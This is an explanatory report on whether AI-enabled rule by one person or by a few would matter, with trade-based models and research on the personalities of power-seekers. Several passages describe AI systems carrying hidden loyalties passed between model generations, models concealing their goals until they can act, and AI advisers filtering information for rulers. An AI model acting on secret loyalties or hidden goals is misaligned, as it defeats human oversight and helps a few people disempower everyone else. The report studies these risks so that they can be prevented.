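# Rule by a few people versus rule by one in AI-enabled futures

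## What it means for one person or a few to rule with AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a very small number of people take control of a country, and perhaps of the world. Writers on this danger mostly treat one ruler and a handful of rulers as a single case. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how "a small group" or "just one person" could seize a state, and most of its reasoning applies to both. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise covers any outcome in which a tiny number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Both organisations want to prevent such an outcome. A narrower question is how much it would matter, if prevention failed, whether one person or several were in control.

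People disagree, for largely unrelated reasons, about how much it matters whether one person or a few rule with AI. Those who object to concentrated power because it is unjust and leaves nearly everyone without a say will see almost no difference between one ruler and ten. The number may matter a good deal to those who care mainly about what the rulers would do with the world, since ten people might include one with unusually good values, and they could bargain and argue with one another. But concern for consequences can also favour a single ruler. 80,000 Hours, while arguing against concentrated power, grants that one country holding all the power would remove the risk of war between great powers. Others think that anyone advised by superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task) would eventually reason their way to decent values, so the number hardly matters.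 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are much more pessimistic in *AI-enabled coups*, and suggest that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI systems doing so.

Comparing rule by one person with rule by a few assumes that AI systems do what their controllers want. If they did not, the AI systems would rule, and it would make little difference how many humans were nominally in charge. How either form of rule compares with democracy is a separate question, since rule by five people could be far better than rule by one and still far worse than a free society.

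### Why rulers have always needed other people

No dictator has ever ruled alone. Dictators need soldiers to fire, officials to pass on orders, and workers to produce what the state needs. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, leak the plan or join a rival. Forethought counts this reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders among the most important checks on power in history. Coups also depend on cooperation. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but only where they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

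A ruler must also satisfy a smaller group closer to the top. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could stage a coup or a leadership challenge. The head of a company faces a similar threat from the board and senior executives. "One-man rule" has therefore always meant rule by one man at the head of a coalition that he must keep content.

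AI could gradually loosen this dependence, starting with labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours notes, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. For projects of that size, somebody has to persuade a great many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person, if a copy needed no more computation than a human brain. That would match the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. Physical work would also need robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

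Once AI systems can fight, a ruler no longer has to persuade soldiers. Once they can administer and watch a population, the ruler can do without most officials, and strikes lose their force because AI can do the strikers' work. Accomplices are the last people the ruler can do without, and Forethought points out that a coup leader who needed human supporters at first could later replace even the closest of them with loyal AI systems.

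Some of this could happen without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. Governments, for instance, have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. A government that drew nearly all its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason, regardless of its constitution.

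Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey one person by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the army. But that pressure could fail in several ways. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable argument for systems that put presidential orders first. Developers might also train a military system to follow both the law and the president without settling which prevails when the two conflict, and there may be no time to settle it during a war scare.

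AI systems could also obey someone secretly. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after, until systems with that loyalty were running inside the armed forces. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act on them, though Forethought described the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The evidence for this whole sequence of events consists of incentives and small demonstrations, and no coup of this kind has taken place.

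If AI systems did become completely obedient, one person could, for the first time, rule almost literally alone. The ruler could still attend to only a tiny part of the world's affairs, so AI systems would make most decisions by estimating what the ruler wanted. Such rule might also outlast the ruler. 80,000 Hours observes that a government run by AI systems could keep a dictator's values in force permanently, even after the dictator died. The effects of who happened to hold power, and with whom, might then never be reversed.

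### Who counts as a ruler

Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower the majority, in a way that reinforces itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

This report uses *powerholder*, a term that appears in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, to mean a person with a real say over how the world's resources are used after AI has removed everyone else's leverage. An *autocracy* has one powerholder, and an *oligarchy* has from two to a few dozen. Titles don't determine who is a powerholder, so a minister whom the ruler can dismiss without consequence is not one, though a financier who holds no office may be.

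Oligarchs can hold their power jointly or separately. Under *joint control*, several powerholders direct one AI system or one state. For example, five officials might each hold a key to a single national AI system that acts on an order only when three of them approve it. Under *separate control*, each powerholder commands their own AI system and forces. The leaders of the United States and China would have separate control if each had automated their own army and no longer depended on anyone in their own country.

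The two arrangements fail in different ways. The five key-holders have no armies to use against each other, but any three of them can shut out the other two, and one who forged the keys would gain sole control. The two national leaders cannot vote each other out of power, but they can go to war. An argument that shared rule would be peaceful, or that it would last, can therefore hold for one arrangement but not the other.

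Power may also be shared only on paper. Suppose that a council of nine votes on every question, but only its chair can give the AI system orders or change whom it obeys. This is an autocracy, because if the chair loses a vote and ignores it, the other eight members cannot order the AI system to carry out the council's decision.

In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, it is harder to tell who rules. The US government places all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex AI, obtains three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, the executives of Apex and a second company, Paradox, have systems that draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. The executives could seize the council outright but don't need to,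 because they are already the only members with a real say in its decisions.

### Routes to one ruler and to a few

A head of state has the shortest path to ruling with AI. Presidents and party leaders often already have formal command of the army, and once AI systems loyal to them have replaced enough soldiers, they can use those systems against the courts and the legislature. Because a chain of command ends in one person, this route leads most naturally to autocracy.

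The leaders of an AI company would start with their control of the technology. If they had exclusive access to the strongest systems, they might use them to plant secret loyalties in military AI, hack it, or build their own force unnoticed. Forethought gives the fictional example of Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project, replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has those systems secretly build the same loyalty into all later ones. He eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House. Reeves ends up as the sole ruler, but a few executives could rule together if they shared their access.

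A head of government and a company could also act together, with the leader supplying legal authority and the company supplying the AI. There would be at least two powerholders at first, and they would come from different institutions. Forethought's work on moral diversity suggests that two such groups might disagree more usefully than a group drawn from one company or one administration.

Power can also concentrate through wealth, though more slowly. As AI takes over labour, income moves from wages to the owners of capital. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country that kept a monopoly on the best AI, and outgrew everyone else for long enough, could end up with more than 99% of the world's resources. Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the organisation's profile, sketched a United States in which candidates win by offering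 the nicest handouts while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This route alone seems more likely to leave many owners in charge than one, unless someone then seizes power.

Controlling one state falls short of controlling the world, because no single government makes all the important decisions today. Davidson and colleagues think the best strategy for someone who wants to rule the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country leads in AI and expand from there. If two countries were equally advanced in AI, a coup in each would produce two rulers, each controlling one country.

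In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges, who writes for Forethought and posts as nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes to this outcome are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is more reliable than the percentages. The 23% also doesn't separate rule by one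 person from rule by a group of up to two dozen.

At the end of 2026 nobody is a powerholder in the sense defined above. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most advanced AI, and Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Stead and Hobbs, and Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips in the first quarter of the year. Public oversight is thin. In September company executives and President Trump signed a safety commitment, but it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. More people share in the ownership of AI companies than in running them. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its roughly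 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, which Herbst (2026), in *Fourteen to One*, compares with the $432 billion owned by the poorest third of American households. All these people still depend on staff, suppliers, investors and courts.

### Two meanings of "much better"

Futures can be scored as a share of *attainable value*, the value of the best future that could be reached, to compare rule by one person with rule by a few. The best future scores 100%, one a third as good scores 33%, and one with more suffering than good scores below zero. Since nobody knows in advance who would rule, the relevant scores are averages. For example, a ruler equally likely to bring about a future worth 80% or one worth nothing scores 40%.

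The scale depends on moral views that are themselves unsettled. Someone who thinks a safe and prosperous life for everyone on Earth is nearly all that matters might score a kind dictator's rule at 90%. If the other galaxies stayed empty, the score might fall below 1% for someone who thinks each further galaxy of flourishing lives adds as much value as the last. Forethought assumes the second, more demanding view in its work on moral diversity.

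"Much better" can then mean several times as good, or many percentage points closer to the best. The invented figures below show how much these two measures can differ.

| Score with one ruler | Score with a few rulers | Times as good | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 |

The top row is what we would expect if a good future required a ruler with values found in one person in 10,000, and there were ten rulers instead of one. Ten rulers would be ten times as good as one, but nearly everything would be lost in both cases.

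Points are a better guide than ratios to how much effort the difference between rule by one and rule by a few deserves. Suppose a policy shifted one percentage point of probability from rule by one to rule by a few. It would add a hundredth of the points gained, which is 0.25 points in the bottom row and 0.0009 in the top row, nearly 280 times less. Ratios are useful when good values are rare but their exact frequency is unknown. Ten independent rulers are then almost ten times as likely as one to include someone with good values, whether the true frequency is one in a thousand or one in a million. A person can therefore be confident of the ratio with no idea of the points. But the ratio is meaningless if the score with one ruler is zero or negative.

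The number of rulers could move the score in these ways:

- Each additional ruler is another chance that somebody in power has rare and very good values.
- Each is also another chance of someone cruel or reckless, whom the rest may be unable to restrain.
- Rulers from the same office or company may be so alike that five of them add little to one.
- A ruler whose wants are soon met leaves resources for the others, and one who always wants more competes for all of them.
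- Rulers with different values can trade, or pay together for things they all value, a possibility that Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explores.
- Equals can contradict a ruler to whom dependants and flattering AI systems would only say yes.
- Colleagues whose consent a ruler needs can block some blunders and atrocities.
- One member may oust the others, which would cut short whatever good the sharing did.
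- Rulers with separate forces may fight, and destroy much of what they were fighting over.
- AI systems that no single ruler can redirect might enforce bargains that rulers could otherwise break.

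## How the odds of a good future change with the number of rulers

Sharing the world among more rulers does not make the future better on average unless something else changes too. Suppose the rulers are a random sample from one pool of people, and each uses an equal share of the world's resources without regard to the others. Suppose also that value is linear in resources, so a ruler with a tenth of the resources achieves a tenth of what they would with everything. If people in the pool would score 40% on average when ruling alone, each of ten rulers adds 4% on average, so the total still averages 40%, as it would with any other number of rulers.

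Adding rulers narrows the spread of outcomes without changing the average. If half the people in the pool would score 80% as sole ruler and the other half would score zero, the result with one ruler is always 40 points away from the average. With ten, good and bad shares partly cancel out, and the typical distance from the average (the standard deviation) falls to about 13 points. The narrower spread may matter a great deal to anyone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes, but it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the average.

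The same arithmetic applies to rare and very good values. Suppose one person in 10,000 would create the best possible future and everyone else would create nothing of value. Ten rulers are about ten times as likely as one to include such a person, but that person would control only a tenth of the resources. The average score is 0.01% in both cases.

If value is linear, the number of rulers can change the average in only two ways. Rulers may influence how the others use their shares, through trade, argument or war. The people who rule in groups may also differ from those who rule alone, because a plot that needs ten accomplices could attract different people from one that a single person can carry out.

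### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

Forethought's article on moral diversity uses a simple model, which it credits to the philosopher William MacAskill, to show how trade could make extra rulers valuable. The model has three types of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* have the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. *Rivals* want just as much of the universe for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space pristine, filling it with copies of themselves, or creating minds that flourish only by some other standard. *Easygoers* are satisfied with much less. They might want a pleasant utopia for humans across the Milky Way and care little about what happens beyond it.

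After AI has made settling space possible, the rulers auction off its resources. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours but leave the more distant galaxies cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals buy these and split them. The distant galaxies contain nearly all the resources, so if bodhisattvas and rivals start out equally rich on average, the future achieves roughly B/(B + R) of the attainable value, where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals. If all the rulers are easygoers, nobody does anything valuable with the distant galaxies, and the future achieves about none of the attainable value, even if life in the Milky Way is pleasant.

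Let *p* be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the pool and *q* the proportion of rivals. Forethought describes what happens when rulers are few and when they are many, and the formula below, which is not in its article, follows from the same assumptions. The chance that all N rulers are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N. In every other case at least one ruler wants the distant galaxies, and each ruler who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q). The bodhisattvas' average share is therefore p/(p + q), regardless of how many rulers are competing. Multiplying that share by the chance that anyone competes at all gives the expected score:

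p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the expected score approaches p/(p + q) but never exceeds it, however many rulers there are. The table gives the expected score under several assumptions about how common the two types are.

| Bodhisattvas | Rivals | 1 ruler | 2 rulers | 5 rulers | 10 rulers | 25 rulers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
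| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.25% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 19.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 25% | 37.5% | 48.4% | 49.95% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 0.019% | 0.041% | 0.065% | 0.093% | 0.10% |

In the top row, a hundred rulers would reach about 1%, and it would take 10,000 to reach 43%. In the third row, two rulers are enough for half of the possible gain, and five for nearly all of it.

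Each extra ruler adds less than the last because a newcomer raises the expected score only if everyone already in power is an easygoer. If someone in power already wants the distant galaxies, the newcomer might be a bodhisattva who improves the split or a rival who worsens it, and these effects cancel out on average. Adding one ruler to a group of N therefore raises the expected score by p × (1 − p − q)^N. A second ruler nearly doubles the score if bodhisattvas and rivals are both rare, but multiplies it by only 1.5 if each makes up a quarter of the pool.

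The model is less reliable in the third row because it assumes that easygoers greatly outnumber everyone else. If half of all rulers wanted the distant galaxies, the galaxies would no longer be cheap, and rulers with incompatible plans for the whole universe might prefer fighting to bidding. In the bottom row, rivals are common and bodhisattvas are rare, so rivals end up with almost everything. Forethought accepts that a few bodhisattvas add little value once more than about a tenth of powerholders are rivals.

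Trade accounts for the whole difference between this model and the baseline. In both, a bodhisattva among ten rulers starts with a tenth of the resources. In the baseline, which has no trade, the bodhisattva's share stays at a tenth. In this model, the other nine rulers, all easygoers, sell their distant galaxies for very little, and the bodhisattva gets to use nearly the whole universe.

### How rare good rulers might be

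Forethought estimates the proportion of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good as they see it. Of those, 10% to 50% might reflect on their values in the right way. Of that smaller group, 1% to 100% might have started from moral intuitions that lead to the right conclusions. Multiplying the low ends gives one person in a million, and the high ends give one in four.

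Rivals may be about as common as bodhisattvas, because both types keep wanting more resources long after most people would be content, and both care about distant galaxies and remote times. If so, Forethought expects logarithmic returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in the number of rulers adds about the same amount of value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million rulers. Returns are logarithmic because nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are, and each tenfold increase covers another part of the possible range. A few hundred rulers are enough to make one bodhisattva likely if they are one in a hundred people, but it takes a few hundred thousand if they are one in 100,000.

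Suppose that the share of people who are bodhisattvas is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one in a million and one in four, and that rivals are exactly as common as bodhisattvas. Under the formula, the expected score is then 2% with one ruler, 3.5% with two, 6.4% with five, 9% with ten and 12.6% with 25. Ten rulers would score about four and a half times as high as one, a gain of seven percentage points. However, 90% of the lone ruler's 2% comes from cases where more than one person in 40 is a bodhisattva, and the assumption that easygoers are plentiful is weakest in those cases.

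Forethought combines this model with others, on funding shared goods and on reflection among equals, and estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million. It suspects the true figure is higher, since the models leave out unfairness and the bad character of people who seize power. A handful of rulers is far below even that range, but if returns are logarithmic, going from one ruler to ten helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important, more so than preventing broader concentrations of power such as rising wealth inequality.

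According to the article, these results are very sensitive to guesses about quantities that are hard to estimate. The guesses have also had little public scrutiny. Forethought's page on the EA Forum, a discussion site, dates the article to 14 April 2026 and shows no comments on it.

### Rulers who could destroy everything

Having more rulers also raises the chance that one of them is disastrous. Forethought adds a fourth type, the *destroyer*, whose presence reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might value expanding through space as fast as possible, and start a race that wastes most of what the others wanted. Another might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached, or threaten to trigger it to extort concessions and then carry out the threat.

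Forethought estimates, in what it calls a wild guess, that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. On that estimate, adding rulers helps until there are about 10,000 of them and does harm beyond that. With few rulers, the future is probably worth almost nothing anyway, so a destroyer has little to destroy. Once the group is large enough that it probably includes a bodhisattva, each new ruler might ruin a future that would otherwise be good.

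This danger hardly affects the comparison for a handful of rulers. If *d* is the proportion of destroyers, the expected score becomes p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]. If bodhisattvas and rivals are both rare, ten rulers remain better than one unless destroyers make up more than about 22% of the pool, and two remain better than one unless destroyers make up nearly half. Even the highest rate that Forethought considers, one in 10,000, lowers the expected score of ten rulers by about 0.1%.

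Forethought also thinks it unlikely that one person could destroy so much alone. The other rulers would probably see the danger and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. But the calculation assumes that the worst outcome is an empty universe. A ruler who created suffering on a vast scale would bring the score below zero, so it would take far fewer such people to reverse the result.

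### Whether the easygoers would sell cheaply

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, explains why a small minority might get most of what it wants through trade. A multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners prefer the money. Similarly, a majority who want a familiar kind of utopia could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to a minority who want as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get a future close to the best they can imagine. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them at almost no cost and making contracts impossible to break.

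With only two or three rulers there would be no real auction, and an easygoer who was the only seller could demand a lot in return. But an easygoer wants more of the Milky Way, and a bodhisattva can give up even a large part of it and lose almost nothing.

Trade also doesn't have to work perfectly for several rulers to be better than one. Suppose again that bodhisattvas are very rare. If a bodhisattva among ten rulers ended up with half of the distant galaxies instead of all of them, ten rulers would still be about five times as good as one. The advantage would disappear only if the bodhisattva kept no more than the original tenth. That could easily happen under joint control, where the other nine could vote to use the galaxies differently or leave them alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority might ban things it values little but a minority values highly.

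If no trade took place, force might decide who got what. In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) sees no reason why people with the right values would be more likely to win.

A more serious doubt is whether easygoers would stay easygoing. A ruler who already has everything money could once buy may start to want things they can always want more of, so there may be many more rivals than there are today. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 10,000 had altruistic preferences when the bargaining took place, such people would make up about one in 1,000 of those with linear preferences of any kind. That implies that about a tenth of all people would have linear preferences, nearly all of them rivals, as in the bottom row of the table. The odds of a good future would still be more than six times as high with ten rulers as with one, but the gain would be only about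 0.055 percentage points, and even a million rulers could not raise the odds above 0.1%.

Bargaining can also do harm. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives up resources. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with good values may be less willing to make such threats, and so could lose most of what they own to people who are willing. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Only shared rule carries this risk, because a lone ruler has no fellow ruler to threaten.

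### How different the rulers are

The formula treats each ruler as a separate draw from the whole of humanity. Forethought calls this a major limitation of its modelling and says it is worse for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to know one another and come from the same background.

Another problem is that the people who seize power may be worse than average, even if they still differ from one another. Suppose bodhisattvas are ten times rarer among them than among the public, one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000. Ten rulers would still be about ten times as good as one, but the expected score would rise from 0.001% to 0.01%. With rulers chosen at random from the public, it would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%.

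### One correct and linear morality

MacAskill suggests that people who do not believe in objective moral truth can still use the model by reading "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. The arithmetic stays the same, but *p* then varies from person to person. Someone whose considered values are shared by one human in a hundred has good reason to prefer ten rulers to one, while for someone whose values are shared by one in a billion, both prospects are practically worthless.

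The assumption that value grows linearly with resources matters more. If value grows with the square root of resources instead, a tenth of the universe, well used, is worth 32% of the whole. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and nobody trades. Ten rulers with equal shares then achieve about 0.03% of the possible value on average, three times the 0.01% expected from one ruler, because a bodhisattva with a tenth of the resources can produce much more than a tenth of the value. Forethought likewise expects diminishing returns to strengthen the case for having more varied rulers.

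That stops being true if returns diminish so fast that an easygoer's utopia is already close to the best possible future, because a second or a tenth ruler would then add little.

### If almost any ruler would come to good values

The number of rulers would hardly matter if superintelligent advice led almost all of them to good values. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their essay's drafts believed that even a world dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a future at least half as good as the best. If 90% of people would become bodhisattvas and 5% rivals, one ruler would score 90%, and adding rulers could raise the score to about 95% at most.

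This view is worth taking seriously for several reasons. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and many of their disagreements are really about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Opinion on slavery, democracy and the position of women has improved over the last few centuries. Human brains may also be badly suited to philosophy. The essay quotes Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". AI systems could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, and could simulate where a ruler's thinking would lead after millions of years.

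MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people today agree less deeply than they seem to. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are ultimately for. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires both want to cure diseases. But with unlimited technology, the first might aim for an undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any desires remain, which the second would consider a disaster. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

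Social pressure produces some of the agreement too. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler nobody could pressure would have no such reason to change. Past progress also depended on mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and argued their case. Animals cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. If AI took away the leverage of everyone except the rulers, most humans would be in a similar position.

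Good advice helps only a ruler who wants it. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish between caring about particular things that happen to be good, such as helping the poor, and wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Only people with the second attitude would change course if they learned they had been wrong about what is good. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. A ruler could use superintelligence the same way, or could remain selfish.

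Even a very wealthy ruler might give little away. If selfish wants were easier to satisfy than the wish to do good, a weak altruist with a galaxy to spare should give most of it away, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that selfish wants can be endless too. A ruler might want ever more years of bliss, or more shrines than a competitor has. They estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about people a billion times richer, but it gives no sign that people spend mostly on others once their own needs are met.

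A related hope is that altruists will win out over time because they save more and plan further ahead. This requires competition between people with different values, which would not exist under a single ruler. Even with several rulers, the hope would fail if they settled the important questions early and permanently.

The essay's most general argument applies whatever the psychology of the rulers. If there are objective moral truths, they may well be strange and unwelcome. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates a person to act on it, rulers might avoid learning truths that would require them to give something up. If it doesn't, they could learn the truth and ignore it. Without objective moral truths, nothing makes people who start with different views converge. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have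 them. When few futures come close to the best one, a small disagreement of that sort could lose most of the value by either utilitarian's standards.

These arguments are strong against the claim that nearly everyone would converge, but much weaker against the claim that some people would. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think the most likely way to reach a future at least half as good as the best is for a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, to find the right values and trade with the rest. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, but he settled on 5% to 10% after working through the arguments.

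The number of rulers also makes the most difference, in percentage points, when convergence is partial. If about one person in nine would become a bodhisattva and another one in nine a rival, one ruler would score 11% and ten would score 46%, provided that trade still worked as the model assumes. The gain is much smaller if convergence is all or nothing. If there were an even chance that nearly every ruler would come to the right values, and otherwise only one in 10,000 would, one ruler would score about 50% and ten would score only about 0.05 percentage points more.

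## How alike the few would be, and what one cruel member could do

Five colleagues who seize power together are unlikely to differ as much as five strangers would. The leader of a secret plot recruits trusted acquaintances, often from the same office, where their employer has already selected them for similar talents and perhaps a similar outlook. Anyone who strongly objected to the leader's aims would refuse to join or would never hear of the plot. Sharing one AI system could make the group even more alike. In a comment on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate on the discussion site LessWrong between Seth Herd and a user called cousin_it, a reader points out that an AI adviser could steer a ruler towards utilitarianism, Confucianism or an ideology of its own making. A shared adviser might steer all five people towards the same ideology.

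A simple way to allow for this is to assume that with probability *r* the whole group shares one set of values, and that otherwise its members are independent. A group with one set of values scores the same as one ruler, so the expected score is:

r × (score with one ruler) + (1 − r) × (score with N independent rulers)

In the earlier case, a quarter of candidates are bodhisattvas and a quarter are rivals, so one ruler scores 25% and five independent rulers score 48.4%. If r is 0.8, five rulers score 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 48.4%, or about 29.7%. The gain from having five rulers instead of one shrinks from 23 percentage points to less than five. Adding more rulers of the same kind hardly helps, since even a thousand would score only 30%. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000, five such rulers score 1.8 times as much as one, while five independent rulers would score five times as much.

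Nobody has measured *r*, and people's backgrounds are a poor guide to it, because it depends on whether the rulers would use the world's resources differently after thinking it over. Two engineers with the same employer and the same politics might disagree completely about what to do with distant galaxies. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist have opposed aims, but if each wants to fill the universe with their own nation, they are alike in not being bodhisattvas.

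A coalition of rival groups should still do better than a group from one company. Suppose a president's inner circle and the leaders of an AI company take power together, and the members of each group are all alike but the two groups are independent of each other. The groups count as two rulers, whatever their size, and score 37.5%. Five people from one company would match that only if *r* were below about 0.47.

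### Whether contests for power favour the ruthless

Tom Davidson argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that someone who took over the world would probably be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits. These are narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse). He adds that humans, unlike most imaginable AI systems, may do terrible things out of sadism or revenge.

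Davidson also sees two reasons for less pessimism. First, people with these traits often mistreat others because they gain from it, and a ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have little to gain. Second, whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and freedom than on their long-term goals. People who seize power would therefore tend to lack scruples, but they might still have altruistic goals. Herd doubts that scruples would hold people back for long if their AI told them that refusing power would probably lead to disaster.

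Davidson offers no data on people who seize power, but psychologists have studied politicians. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compares 14 leaders whom observers often describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump, with 143 other candidates in elections between 2016 and 2019. More than 1,800 scholars rated the candidates' personalities from 0 to 4, with about six raters for each. The 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the others 2.15. They also scored higher for narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18). The gaps were smaller between the 14 and other right-wing politicians, who averaged 2.55 for psychopathy.

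These ratings are weak evidence about what helps people rise. The scholars leaned slightly to the left, answered only two questions per trait, and already knew how each leader had behaved. Most research on politicians has the same problem. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians, and 32 of them relied at least partly on outsiders' judgements. In some, academics and people who had lived under Adolf Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong-il gave these dictators high scores for sadism. Anyone who knows that a ruler ordered massacres will probably rate that ruler as sadistic, so a high score doesn't show that sadism brought the ruler to power.

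A better test measures personality before anyone has power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, did this with 457 people in one study and 214 in another. The participants took personality tests as students at American universities, and about 14 years later the researchers measured how much power they had in their organisations. Sociable and assertive students had gained more power, with standardised effects of about 0.25 in both studies. The effects of selfishness and aggression were 0.045 and 0.020, too small to distinguish from zero. Disagreeable people had no advantage even in organisations with a combative culture. They gained power by intimidating others but lost it by being less generous, and the two effects cancelled out.

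Reviews that pool many studies also find only modest effects. In *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019), Landay, Harms and Credé found that men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but women were not. Their abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, suggests that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations "may be overblown". *Narcissism and Leadership*, another such review, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders because they are extraverted, but are no better at leading.

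AI could upset the balance that Anderson and colleagues found between the influence people gain by intimidating others and the influence they lose by being selfish. Selfish people lost influence in their studies because colleagues liked and helped them less. Someone with a workforce of obedient AI systems would not need that help, so intimidation could still bring influence while selfishness no longer reduced it. However, according to Forethought, the most likely coup leaders are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. These people mostly rose while they still depended on others, so the earlier, weaker selection for ruthless people may still apply fairly well to the first potential coup leaders.

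### Whether needing partners keeps out the untrustworthy

When a plot needs several people, each has a reason to avoid anyone likely to betray them afterwards. Cameron Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the workplace findings don't directly cover elections, but toxic politicians may also struggle to keep the alliances they need. Herd similarly argues that power in general often goes to people whom others see as trustworthy and cooperative.

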